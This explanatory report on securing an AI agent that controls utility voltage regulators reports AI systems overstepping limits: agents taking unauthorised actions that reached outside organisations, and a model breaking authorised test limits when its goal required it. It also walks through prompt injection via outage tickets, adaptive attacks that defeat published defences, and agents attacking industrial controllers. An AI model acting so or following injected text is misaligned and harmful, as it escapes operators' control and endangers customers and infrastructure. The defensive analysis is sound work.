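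The utility uses four levels. "Low" means a nuisance, "medium" means wasted work or complaints, "high" means possible damage to equipment or a local outage, and "critical" means danger to life or a wide outage. Within each level, the team considers the factors that OWASP AI Exchange suggests for agents: how much the agent can do without a person, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it, as they can with the tap positions within minutes but not with a burnt-out appliance.

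| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Outage tickets can push a feeder above its voltage limit |
| Access needed | The ability to open several tickets |
| Cause | The agent treats ticket text as an instruction. The gateway counts steps per session and relies on old voltage readings |
| Repeatability | Agent: 24 of 40 runs with the most effective ticket. Gateway: 10 of 10 direct tests |
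| Physical effect | Voltage of 1.075 on the hardware replica until an operator lowers it |
| Severity | High. No person approves the moves, and customers' equipment could fail |
| Remedy | Count steps per feeder across all sessions. Refuse a move until a new voltage reading has arrived since the last one. Always permit moves back towards the band, within the step limit |
| Not tested | Feeders with much rooftop solar, tickets in languages other than English |

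The remedy changes the gateway, not the model. The supplier might prefer to instruct the agent to ignore commands in tickets. This could lower the attack's success rate, but OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls which exist only in a model's instructions are not enforced against prompt injection. Help Net Security quotes the leaders of OWASP's project on language-model applications on the general principle, which is to design the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model.

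A person should reproduce any severe finding before it goes into the report. OWASP treats this as a basic expectation of testing firms. Reproducing the finding also helps the utility, whose engineers will have to justify the cost of the repair.

### Repair and retest

After the programmer corrects the gateway, the testers send the same six tickets again. They also try different wordings and send requests directly to the gateway from 20 sessions at once. The regulator now moves two steps, to 1.0125, and stops. The engineers then replay a day of ordinary requests to check that the new rules do not block useful moves.

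The agent still asks for the needless move in about 60% of runs, because nobody has changed the model. A patient attacker could still bring the feeder to 1.05 in 45 minutes by sending tickets. The testers therefore lower the finding's severity from high to medium instead of closing it. The utility could close it by requiring an operator's approval for any tap move requested in a session in which the agent has read a ticket or an email. The agent would then be slower when a ticket contains useful news, such as a repair in progress, and the utility has to decide whether that matters.

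According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's manual, the July draft also paired each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and added the attack to the automatic tests for later versions of the agent. At the utility, a new alarm sounds whenever three sessions request moves on the same feeder within 15 minutes, and the six tickets join the tests run on every new version.

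### Limited tests in production

CISA and its partners would let an AI system move into production for further testing only after sufficient testing elsewhere, but they don't define "sufficient". For the example utility, a reasonable minimum is no open high or critical findings and a month of running the agent on the hardware replica without an unexplained tap request.

The production test then uses one feeder, preferably one that serves no hospital or clinic. The gateway permits one step per hour and keeps the voltage between 0.98 and 1.02. An operator approves every move, and a switch can return the regulator to its ordinary automatic controller. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of fallback for any process that depends on AI.

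The testers can still check for prompt injection by using a harmless goal. For example, a test ticket might try to make the agent add a particular word to a draft work order. If the word appears, the testers have shown, without moving a tap, that an attacker's text can reach the model through the live ticket system.

CISA (2024) reported on an authorised red-team assessment of a working infrastructure organisation. CISA's testers compromised a human-machine interface, the screen that serves as a dashboard for OT. A tester who reaches such a screen at the example utility should take a picture of it and stop, because the picture is enough evidence that an intruder could have gone further.

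### AI systems as testers

The map has six kinds of input and the Cloud Security Alliance's guide has 12 threat categories, which makes 72 combinations. If the team tries ten wordings of each combination and runs every wording five times, it needs 3,600 attempts. An automated system that took two minutes per attempt would finish in five days, while a person who took ten minutes would need 15 working weeks. These times are assumptions, and some combinations make no sense, but the difference shows why testers want automation.

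A script can do much of this work. An AI system can also adapt its tickets to the agent's responses, all night if needed. It could try combinations that a person would find too tedious, such as six tickets that arrive in the same minute.

The evidence for AI testers is mixed. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared attacks by autonomous AI agents with attacks in which a person guided the AI, using live targets. Both approaches reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needs. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while the guided attacks could be quieter. An autonomous tester is therefore a poor way to find out whether a utility's staff would notice a careful intruder. Noisy activity may also disrupt an old controller.

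PyRIT, a free framework from Microsoft, automates attacks on AI systems, but it is designed to test behaviour that passes through a model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. It would be useful for generating malicious tickets, but the network tester would still have had to look for the flaw in the gateway's step counter, because that flaw lies outside the model.

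A more serious concern is that an AI tester is itself an agent, with tools, a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. It may also be a better hacker than the agent it is testing. A human tester who finds an unexpected connection to a live substation will normally stop and call someone, but an AI tester may treat the connection as another route to its goal. The AI tester is also vulnerable to prompt injection from the system it is attacking.

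### Agents that reached real organisations in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half of the cases reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Services Australia's Medicare portal. In another case, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package.

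The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own count is over 80, so the totals depend on what counts as a case. The cases come from companies that develop the most capable models, and the article names no electricity utility among the outside parties. These cases are still the closest available evidence of what can go wrong when a capable agent runs in a badly isolated test environment.

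Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its test software and operations. Its test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This combination is particularly dangerous because a model told that everything around it is simulated has little reason to treat a real company's server as off limits.

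The example utility could easily make the same mistake. If someone plugged the replica into the wrong network switch, an AI tester could find a real regulator and treat it as simulated, because its instructions describe every regulator that way. Before connecting an AI tester, a person should try to reach the internet, the office network and a live regulator from inside the replica, and confirm that all three attempts fail. The check takes a few minutes and needs repeating after every change to the network.

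Late discovery made some of the incidents worse. TechRadar's article reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so a utility that learned of a stray test after four months might have no record of what the agent had accessed.

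### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It has ten practices in five stages. The table gives examples from each stage and shows how the utility might use them. Several of the examples are based on National Law Review's summary.

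| Stage | Advice | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, use single-use infrastructure, build a fast shutdown | Build a new replica for each test and delete it afterwards |
| Detect | Monitor the agent, keep logs out of its reach, place decoys | Add a fake regulator address that no legitimate program contacts |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop similar agents, revoke credentials | Disconnect the replica, save its logs and cancel the tester's keys |
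| Recover | Rebuild from a known good copy and replay the incident | Confirm that the new controls would have stopped the tester |
| Report | Notify affected parties and meet legal duties | Call the owner of any system the tester reached |

The practices are mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Even at a utility, an AI penetration tester can come close to this description, because it can't do the job if it refuses to attack anything.

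The practices concern control incidents, the agencies' term for cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. One of their examples is an agent that moves physical equipment without authority. Actions that result from prompt injection do not count, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The malicious tickets in the example would therefore cause an ordinary security incident, while the AI tester would cause a control incident if it left the replica on its own initiative and moved a live tap. TechRadar's article criticises this boundary and objects that the advice on monitoring leaves out accounts and access tokens. The second objection applies to the utility, where the gateway's record of separate sessions explained the 12 steps.

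The most important advice for penetration tests is to use AI testers only "where out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". Such harm must be impossible, so it isn't enough that the tester has been told to stay in the replica or has stayed there in the past. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a barrier that works only if everyone has configured it correctly is weak.

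The low-fidelity simulation meets the condition if it has no connection to the utility's networks. The hardware replica also meets it if the regulator in the workshop has no link to the grid and nobody can stand close enough for a fault to injure them. The production test does not meet it, so human testers should carry it out.

A hosted language model complicates this, because both the agent and the AI tester need a connection to the provider's servers. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for any necessary connection. This reduces the risk of escape but does not eliminate it. To meet the condition literally, a utility could run the models on its own machines, but it would then not be testing the hosted service it uses every day. If it tests the hosted service, it should at least make sure that the one permitted connection does not lead back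 to the control network.

An AI tester kept off the live system can still search the replica freely, and a person can then check, one step at a time, whether the live system has the same weakness. In the example, an engineer could confirm the gateway's flaw by comparing its software version and settings with the replica's, without sending any command to a regulator. This approach misses weaknesses that exist only on the live system, and attackers may find those with AI whether or not the utility uses it there. That is a reasonable objection to keeping AI testers off live systems. The agencies list the use of AI to test critical systems as an area for future work, so they too seem to regard the question as unsettled.

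## What tests of AI agents have found

No utility appears to have published results from a penetration test like the invented one, so the evidence about real agents comes from AI companies, government institutes and universities. Most of their tests use agents that do office work, such as answering email or managing files. A few have the agent attack an industrial system, which helps a utility judge how strong an attacker to prepare for.

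### A hijacking test in January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task and reads material that contains a prompt injection. The attack succeeds if the injection makes the agent carry out a malicious task.

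CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack on one model worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the three settings they were not designed for. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a test limited to those attacks would have made it look fairly safe.

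CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks failed nearly every time and others succeeded nearly every time.

The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was one of the more successful tasks and would also do serious harm, so CAISI recommends looking at each task's results as well as the average.

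The test covered one model with simulated tools, and Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the 81% figure is out of date. But later studies have found the same large gap between old attacks and new ones.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to attack agents. In its competition in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. UK AISI sponsored the event and helped coordinate the judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to break its rules in every kind of behaviour they targeted.

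Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into a chat with the agent. The first figure is more relevant to the utility, whose agent reads tickets and vendor email. The combined rate was 12.7%, which the organisers define per user session. Counted per attempt, the rate was only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because a session could include several attempts. Rates from different competitions may therefore not be comparable if they count different things.

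The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt made a model break its rules for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, and ten attempts were enough for nearly all of them on most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the results overstate what a newcomer would achieve in ten attempts. They better indicate what an attacker could achieve after buying or copying a collection of effective attacks.

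In a harder successor test in late 2025, most scenarios required attackers to make the agent perform a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

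Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, despite an attack success rate of only 0.5%. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a utility uses would therefore benefit from practising on a robust one. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

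CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the same data that comparative tests can help buyers choose a model, because models differed sharply in robustness and more capable ones were not always more robust. Although no model was immune, the choice could matter a good deal to the example utility.

Attacking an agent was in some ways easier in the competition than it would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a customer opening an outage ticket would have to guess. But each attack had only one turn, so the results don't cover an attacker who builds up a false story over several messages. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some of them weaker than they would be in real use.

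### Published defences against determined attackers

Companies sell filters and other defences against prompt injection, often with very low reported attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

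The results differed mainly because Nasr's team gave attackers more freedom to adapt. The original tests typically used a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Nasr's team used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, and also held a competition for human attackers.

| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
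| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model | 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

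Fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two examples only about 1% and 2% of the time. The results for MELON also suggest that keeping a defence secret gives limited protection. The human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set.

The percentages don't show which defence is best, because Nasr's team tested each one with the procedure from its original study, and those procedures differed. The team also gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, showed them the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. The example utility's customers would get much less feedback. Nasr's team still considers filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

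All 12 defences in the study try to make a model resist hostile text or to detect that text before it does harm. The results are therefore a strong reason not to rely on a filter to protect the feeder. The study did not test policy gateways or designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what untrusted text can make an agent do, so it is no evidence against fixed limits on tap moves.

### Results for models from 2026

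The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes tests by Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company tested its own model, Beam, and ten others on two sets of simulated tasks, with 1,509 attacks per model in each condition. Every attack used the same template, a message written as if from the user, asking the agent to do something else first.

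The company ran the tests with and without a short policy telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows the results for six of the 11 models on each of the two task sets.

| Model | Attack success without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
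| Beam | 3.1% and 3.6% | 0.3% and 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% and 17.0% | 0.0% and 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% and 38.6% | 5.2% and 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% and 45.4% | 1.1% and 4.6% |

The policy helped every model that needed it and barely affected Beam's ordinary work, so a utility has little reason to leave it out. But it is the same kind of defence as Spotlighting, which also looked excellent until attackers adapted. Reflection AI acknowledges that its results measure resistance to one fixed attack, so even a perfect score over 1,509 attempts does not show resistance to other attacks.

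Scores can also change quickly between versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the malicious message in 17.9% of attacks on the first set of tasks, while V4.1 Flash never did. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models. A utility could easily misjudge a model if it chose or rejected it based on an older version's reputation.

Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an adaptive automated system. The system had up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and the prompt injection test used 85 scenarios from coding and personal assistance. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the system eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it against Claude models, so a system trained against Beam might have done better.

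For the example utility, whose customers can open tickets at any time, Gray Swan's result matters more than the low rates for a single standard attack.

The attack success rates that developers publish for their own models are most useful when they are high. If a simple, well-known attack works on a model 45% of the time, a utility should not let that model request tap moves without other safeguards. A low rate on the same test mainly rules out the easiest attacks. Developers' comparisons between models are more useful than the individual percentages because developers can test every model under the same conditions. Reflection AI's comparison is fairly credible because several competitors did better than its own model.

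Outside tests are better at showing whether a determined attacker can succeed, but they are not fully independent. Reflection AI paid for Gray Swan's work and published the results itself. AI companies also sponsored the public competitions, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the second one. Favouritism was harder in that competition because participants competed for prize money without seeing the names of the models they attacked, and because UK AISI and CAISI received the full data.

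The 11 models in the Beam report do not include the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which many utilities would probably use. The competition described by Dziemian and colleagues included 2025 versions of such models. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, most recently in August, and is running a three-week contest against complete commercial agents. Results from that contest should be more relevant to a utility than any test of a model alone.

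### Agents that attack industrial controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a malicious goal and a network connection to a programmable logic controller (PLC), whereas in the studies described so far the agent was the target of the attack. The tests used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers, each connected to a computer that simulated a physical process, such as a heater or a set of linked water tanks. The agent was told the controller's network address and what the process did, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change.

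Five models each attacked every combination of four controllers and four simulated processes three times. Each agent had an hour and 100 actions. An attack counted as a success only if the process stayed in a harmful state, such as a temperature above 130°C, for 30 seconds. Of the 240 runs, 75 (31.3%) succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Controller and process pairs with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairs with success in all three runs |
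|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounted for half of the successes. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so some of the other models may have been less willing rather than less able. Newer versions of Kimi and DeepSeek have appeared, so the table probably understates the capability of the models attackers can now use.

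Failures clustered at two points. In 98 runs, the agent could not read any data from the controller, and 96 of those runs involved the same two controllers, which use less familiar protocols. In 141 of the 142 runs where the agent could read data, it could also change some. But in 62 runs, the agent changed a value that affected the process but could not keep the process in the harmful state, often because the control program counteracted the change.

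Zhou and colleagues warn against relying on an unfamiliar protocol for protection. When they gave agents a software controller with a common protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and achieved the physical goal in half of them. In a matched set of runs, the share of agents that went from a relevant change to lasting harm rose from 44% to 64% when they could see more readings from the process.

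This last result matters for the example utility because its agent has years of sensor history and permission to request tap moves. Zhou and colleagues advise that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to change equipment. An attacker who took over the agent would get both the data and the ability to request moves, although the gateway would still limit those moves.

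The processes also had protective limits, but some attacks succeeded without bypassing them. The heater's emergency cooling started only above 135°C, and temperatures just below that were also harmful. An upper voltage limit has a similar weakness if keeping a feeder's voltage just below it for days can cause damage.

These runs began after an intruder had already reached the controller's network. At the example utility, an attacker would first have to get into the zone containing the voltage regulators. The controllers accepted changes from anyone who could communicate with them, no operator was watching, and the researchers did not test any of the defences they propose. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI agent could cause a blackout.

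UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that test more of this route, because an agent must complete a long series of steps to reach its target. Some include industrial systems, as Zhou and colleagues note, but an agent succeeds by reaching an objective on the range, not by keeping a physical process in a harmful state. The ranges and PLCBench cover different parts of an attack, and an agent's success on both would be more worrying than success on either alone.

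Some evidence suggests that open-weight models still struggle with attacks that take many steps. Irregular, a security testing company, found that Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the realistic multi-step scenarios. This is mildly reassuring about attackers who want a model they can run without a provider watching. However, it is weak evidence about the strongest closed models, and a human attacker could do the steps that the model can't.

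Gray Swan also checked whether Beam stays within the limits of an authorised test. When Beam could finish a hacking exercise within those limits, it stayed within them in all five runs, but when the only solution was outside them, it broke them in four of five. Five runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results support the case for physically isolating an AI tester, because it may break limits that block its goal.

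IEC 62443 security levels 3 and 4 are for attackers with control-system skills. These results weaken the assumption that such skills are still scarce, because agents in PLCBench acquired much of the necessary knowledge during the attack. A utility engineer who sets a zone at level 2 because only a petty criminal is likely to attack it should now consider whether that criminal might have an agent with the missing skills.

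### How far office results apply to a feeder

The example agent spends most of its time on office work, so office tests apply fairly directly to its handling of tickets, email and work orders. The underlying weakness is also general. CAISI's attacks that worked on office tasks also worked on banking and travel tasks, and one attack template in the 2025 competition worked in about half of the scenarios. Adding a tap-move tool probably wouldn't make an agent immune to such attacks.

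The percentages are harder to apply to critical infrastructure. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents using other tools (4.8%), and suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, an agent that controls voltage could do worse than either, because few developers are likely to have trained their models on outage tickets containing malicious instructions. But attackers may find it harder to write a convincing request about a voltage regulator than one about a calendar.

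Office tests also define success differently. In those tests, the harm is usually complete when the agent sends the email or deletes the file. A tap request still has to pass the gateway, and a single tap move has little effect. Even in PLCBench, where the agents had no gateway to pass, only 75 of 137 relevant changes caused lasting physical harm. An attack success rate from an office test is therefore closer to how often the example agent would make bad requests than to how often customers would suffer damage.

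Multiplying the figures would also be wrong, for example Beam's 3% by PLCBench's 31% to get a 1% risk, because the two percentages do not describe steps in the same attack. Beam's figure is for an agent with narrow permissions that is tricked into following a malicious ticket, while the PLCBench agent is a deliberate attacker with free access to a controller.

### The missing test

No published study appears to test a defended agent in a realistic control environment. Such a test would need an agent with a legitimate job and some access to equipment. It would also need a policy gateway, real controllers connected to a simulated process, attackers who adapt and, ideally, operators on duty.

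Each existing study leaves out something essential. The competitions had skilled attackers, but the agents mostly used office and coding tools. The closest they came to physical equipment was home automation, where one attack tried to make an agent operate a garage door. PLCBench included industrial controllers but no defended agent. Zhou and colleagues also list eight earlier studies of industrial security, none of which combined a live AI agent, a real controller, a responsive process and a check of the physical result. Utilities or their suppliers may have run such tests without publishing them, because a report on a working system would help attackers.

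A trial in a New York office cafeteria is a modest example of how to measure the behavior of an AI agent restricted by safeguards. The agent, Beam, runs a vending business, while Andon Labs, a testing company, enforces a spending cap and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Reflection AI records the actions Beam attempts as well as those it completes, because the controls hide what it would otherwise have done. A later phase will add other participants, some of whom may be hostile.

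A feeder test could use the same approach. Testers would measure how often malicious tickets make the agent request a needless move, how often the gateway allows it, how far the voltage changes and how long an operator takes to notice. A well-protected agent would look dangerous if they published only how often it made such requests. The voltage figures alone would hide the problem if an agent follows every malicious ticket and depends entirely on its gateway to block the resulting requests.

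Until someone publishes such results, the example utility should assume that a persistent attacker will eventually get its agent to request a needless tap move. The 2025 competitions and the 2026 test of Beam make this a reasonable assumption for any current model. No one has published a figure for how well a gateway would contain the damage, so the utility has to measure that on its own replica.

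## Which attacks encryption stops and which it does not

Encryption protects messages between two machines. It is very good at stopping an intruder from reading, altering or resending them, but it has almost no effect on harmful text from someone with permission to send it, such as a malicious ticket written to mislead the agent.

### Four properties of a protected message

People often say "encryption" when they mean several protections that work together. Suppose the gateway sends a voltage regulator the command "lower one step". The utility might want four things:

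- Confidentiality: nobody else on the network can read the command.
- Integrity: if someone changes "lower" to "raise", the regulator notices.
- Authenticity: the regulator can tell that the command came from the gateway.
- Freshness: the regulator can tell a new command from a recording of an old one.

A message can have some of these properties without the others. For a tap command, confidentiality matters least.

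### Authentication codes and digital signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone without the key has changed the message, the two values will almost certainly differ.

Because the agent and the gateway share the key, either could have made the code. Suppose a feeder's voltage rises overnight, and the gateway's log contains a tap request with a valid code. An investigator cannot tell whether the agent sent the request or an intruder in the gateway forged it.

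A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. The agent signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The gateway cannot produce the agent's signature, so a signed request is better evidence of who sent it. Signatures usually take more computation than MACs, so many protocols sign a few important messages and use MACs for the rest.

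Neither method shows why someone sent a message. A thief with a copy of the agent's private key can make valid signatures, and so can the agent after a malicious ticket misleads it.

### How a TLS 1.3 connection begins

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that web browsers use for secure connections, and many other programs use it too. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current standard, a minor update of the earlier TLS 1.3 text. When the example agent connects to the gateway, the two programs first go through a "handshake":

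1. The agent sends a random number, a list of the algorithms it supports and a "key share", which is a public value for agreeing a secret.
2. The gateway chooses the algorithms and replies with its own key share. Both sides can now calculate the same secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The gateway sends its certificate, a file containing its name and public key. An authority that the agent trusts has signed this file.
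4. The gateway signs a summary of the whole handshake so far with its private key. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the private key can make this signature.
5. The gateway sends a MAC of the handshake, using a key that it derives from the shared secret.
6. The agent checks the certificate, the signature and the MAC. It then sends its own MAC, preceded by its own certificate and signature if the gateway asked for them.

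Two programs can agree on a secret even if someone reads every message between them. Suppose the agent and the gateway openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The agent privately picks 6, calculates 5^6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The gateway privately picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15 divided by 23, which is 19. The agent then calculates the remainder of 19^6, the gateway calculates the remainder of 8^15, and both get 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not the private numbers. Trial and error would reveal the private numbers in this example, but with the much larger numbers that TLS uses, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough.

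This exchange does not tell the agent who it shares a secret with. An intruder between the agent and the gateway could agree a separate secret with each, then read everything they send each other. The gateway's signature prevents this because it covers the key shares. If the intruder has replaced them, the signature will not match the handshake the agent saw. The MACs also expose an intruder who deletes the strongest algorithms from the agent's list to force a weaker choice.

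The TLS standard leaves some important decisions to developers, including how a program checks the name in a certificate. If the agent accepts any valid certificate, an intruder with a valid certificate for an unrelated website could pose as the gateway. The client's certificate is also optional. Without it, the connection is encrypted but TLS does not verify the client's identity, so the utility should require certificates from both ends, which is called mutual TLS.

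Both sides create new key shares for every connection, and the 2026 text forbids reusing them. So an attacker who steals the gateway's private key next year can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded today, as long as both programs have erased the old secrets.

### How TLS protects each record

After the handshake, TLS divides the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes and protects each with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any change to it. The sender's algorithm takes the plaintext, the record's header, a secret key and a number used only once. It produces the encrypted text and a tag that works like a MAC.

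The one-time number depends on the record's position in the sequence. Both sides count the records themselves, so the sender does not need to transmit the position. If a copy of record 7 arrives when record 8 is due, decryption produces an error instead of a message, and the receiver must close the connection.

TLS has an optional shortcut that saves time but gives weaker protection. A client that has connected before can send "early data" in its first message. Rescorla warns that the protocol does not guarantee that this data is fresh, so an attacker may be able to replay it on another connection. The utility should therefore not use the shortcut for tap commands.

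### An intruder alters a tap command

An intruder has taken over a network switch between the gateway and a regulator. The gateway approves "lower one step", and the intruder wants the regulator to receive "raise one step".

Encryption without authentication might not prevent this. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret bit, giving 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose that 0 means "lower", 1 means "raise", and the secret bit is 1. When the gateway sends "lower", its 0 is encrypted as 1. The intruder flips that to 0, and the regulator combines it with the secret bit and gets 1, "raise". The intruder can reverse the command this way without decrypting it, and only needs to know where in the message the direction is stored.

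With authenticated encryption, flipping the bit also invalidates the tag. The regulator rejects the record, closes the connection and leaves the tap where it is. The common TLS algorithms use 128-bit tags, so a randomly guessed tag would be right about once in 2^128 attempts. The utility should set an alarm for rejected records, because they are rare on a healthy link.

Resending an old command fails too. If the intruder records a genuine "raise one step" command and sends eight copies, the regulator rejects each one because its position in the sequence is wrong. A command recorded on yesterday's connection fails because today's uses different keys.

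The intruder can still stop commands from arriving by cutting the cable or by altering one record in every new connection, since the regulator closes the connection each time. In the second case, TLS has turned an attack on integrity into an attack on availability. This is usually preferable if the regulator returns to its own automatic controller when it loses contact.

TLS does not prevent delay because it checks the order of records but not their age. The intruder could hold back "raise one step" for ten minutes while demand falls and the voltage rises, then let it through, and the regulator would accept it as the next record. An expiry time on each command solves this if the regulator has a reasonably accurate clock.

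All this assumes that the regulator supports TLS or something similar, and many industrial protocols were designed without such protection. It also assumes that the gateway has not been compromised. If an intruder controls the gateway, TLS protects harmful commands in the same way as useful ones.

### A contractor's account files a malicious ticket

An attacker steals the password to a power-line repair contractor's account on the utility's ticket system. He uses it to file what looks like a note from a field crew, including an instruction to raise a feeder by two steps.

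Every encrypted connection works as intended. The attacker's computer checks the ticket system's certificate, agrees a key with the system and sends the ticket. Another encrypted connection carries the ticket to the agent. The ticket is confidential, intact and fresh, and it is authentic in the limited sense that it came from the contractor's account. The agent then sends the gateway a tap request over mutual TLS, using its own genuine certificate.

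Encryption slightly helps the attacker here because it hides the malicious text from network monitoring. The utility has to inspect tickets after decryption, for example in the ticket system.

A stronger login would make this theft harder, but any customer can open a ticket. The contractor's account mainly makes the note more convincing.

### The argument that encryption cannot prevent prompt injection

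The contractor case follows from three premises:

1. The model must read plaintext to do its work.
2. The model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. A valid sender can transmit hostile content.

If all three are true, hostile text can reach the model even through a secure connection, and the model may act on it. Channel encryption can therefore close only one route for prompt injection, by stopping an intruder from inserting an instruction into someone else's ticket in transit.

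A model may not need plaintext, because computers can do some calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. This could hide customers' tickets from a cloud provider. But the model would still have to process each ticket's meaning. The method is useful only because it gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation, so a malicious ticket would mislead the model in the same way.

The utility could also keep free text away from the model by having a fixed program pass on only the feeder number, time and fault code from a form. This would work well for routine faults, since an attacker can't fit a persuasive instruction into a fault code. But the protection comes from limiting the input to those fields, so the agent would miss anything useful in the free text, such as a customer's report of a burning smell from a transformer.

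### Instructions, data and the comparison with SQL injection

The most disputed premise is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defends it by comparing prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

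SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters SQL in a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into its own instruction to the database, which then runs the attacker's SQL. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input apart from the instruction so that the database treats it only as a value.

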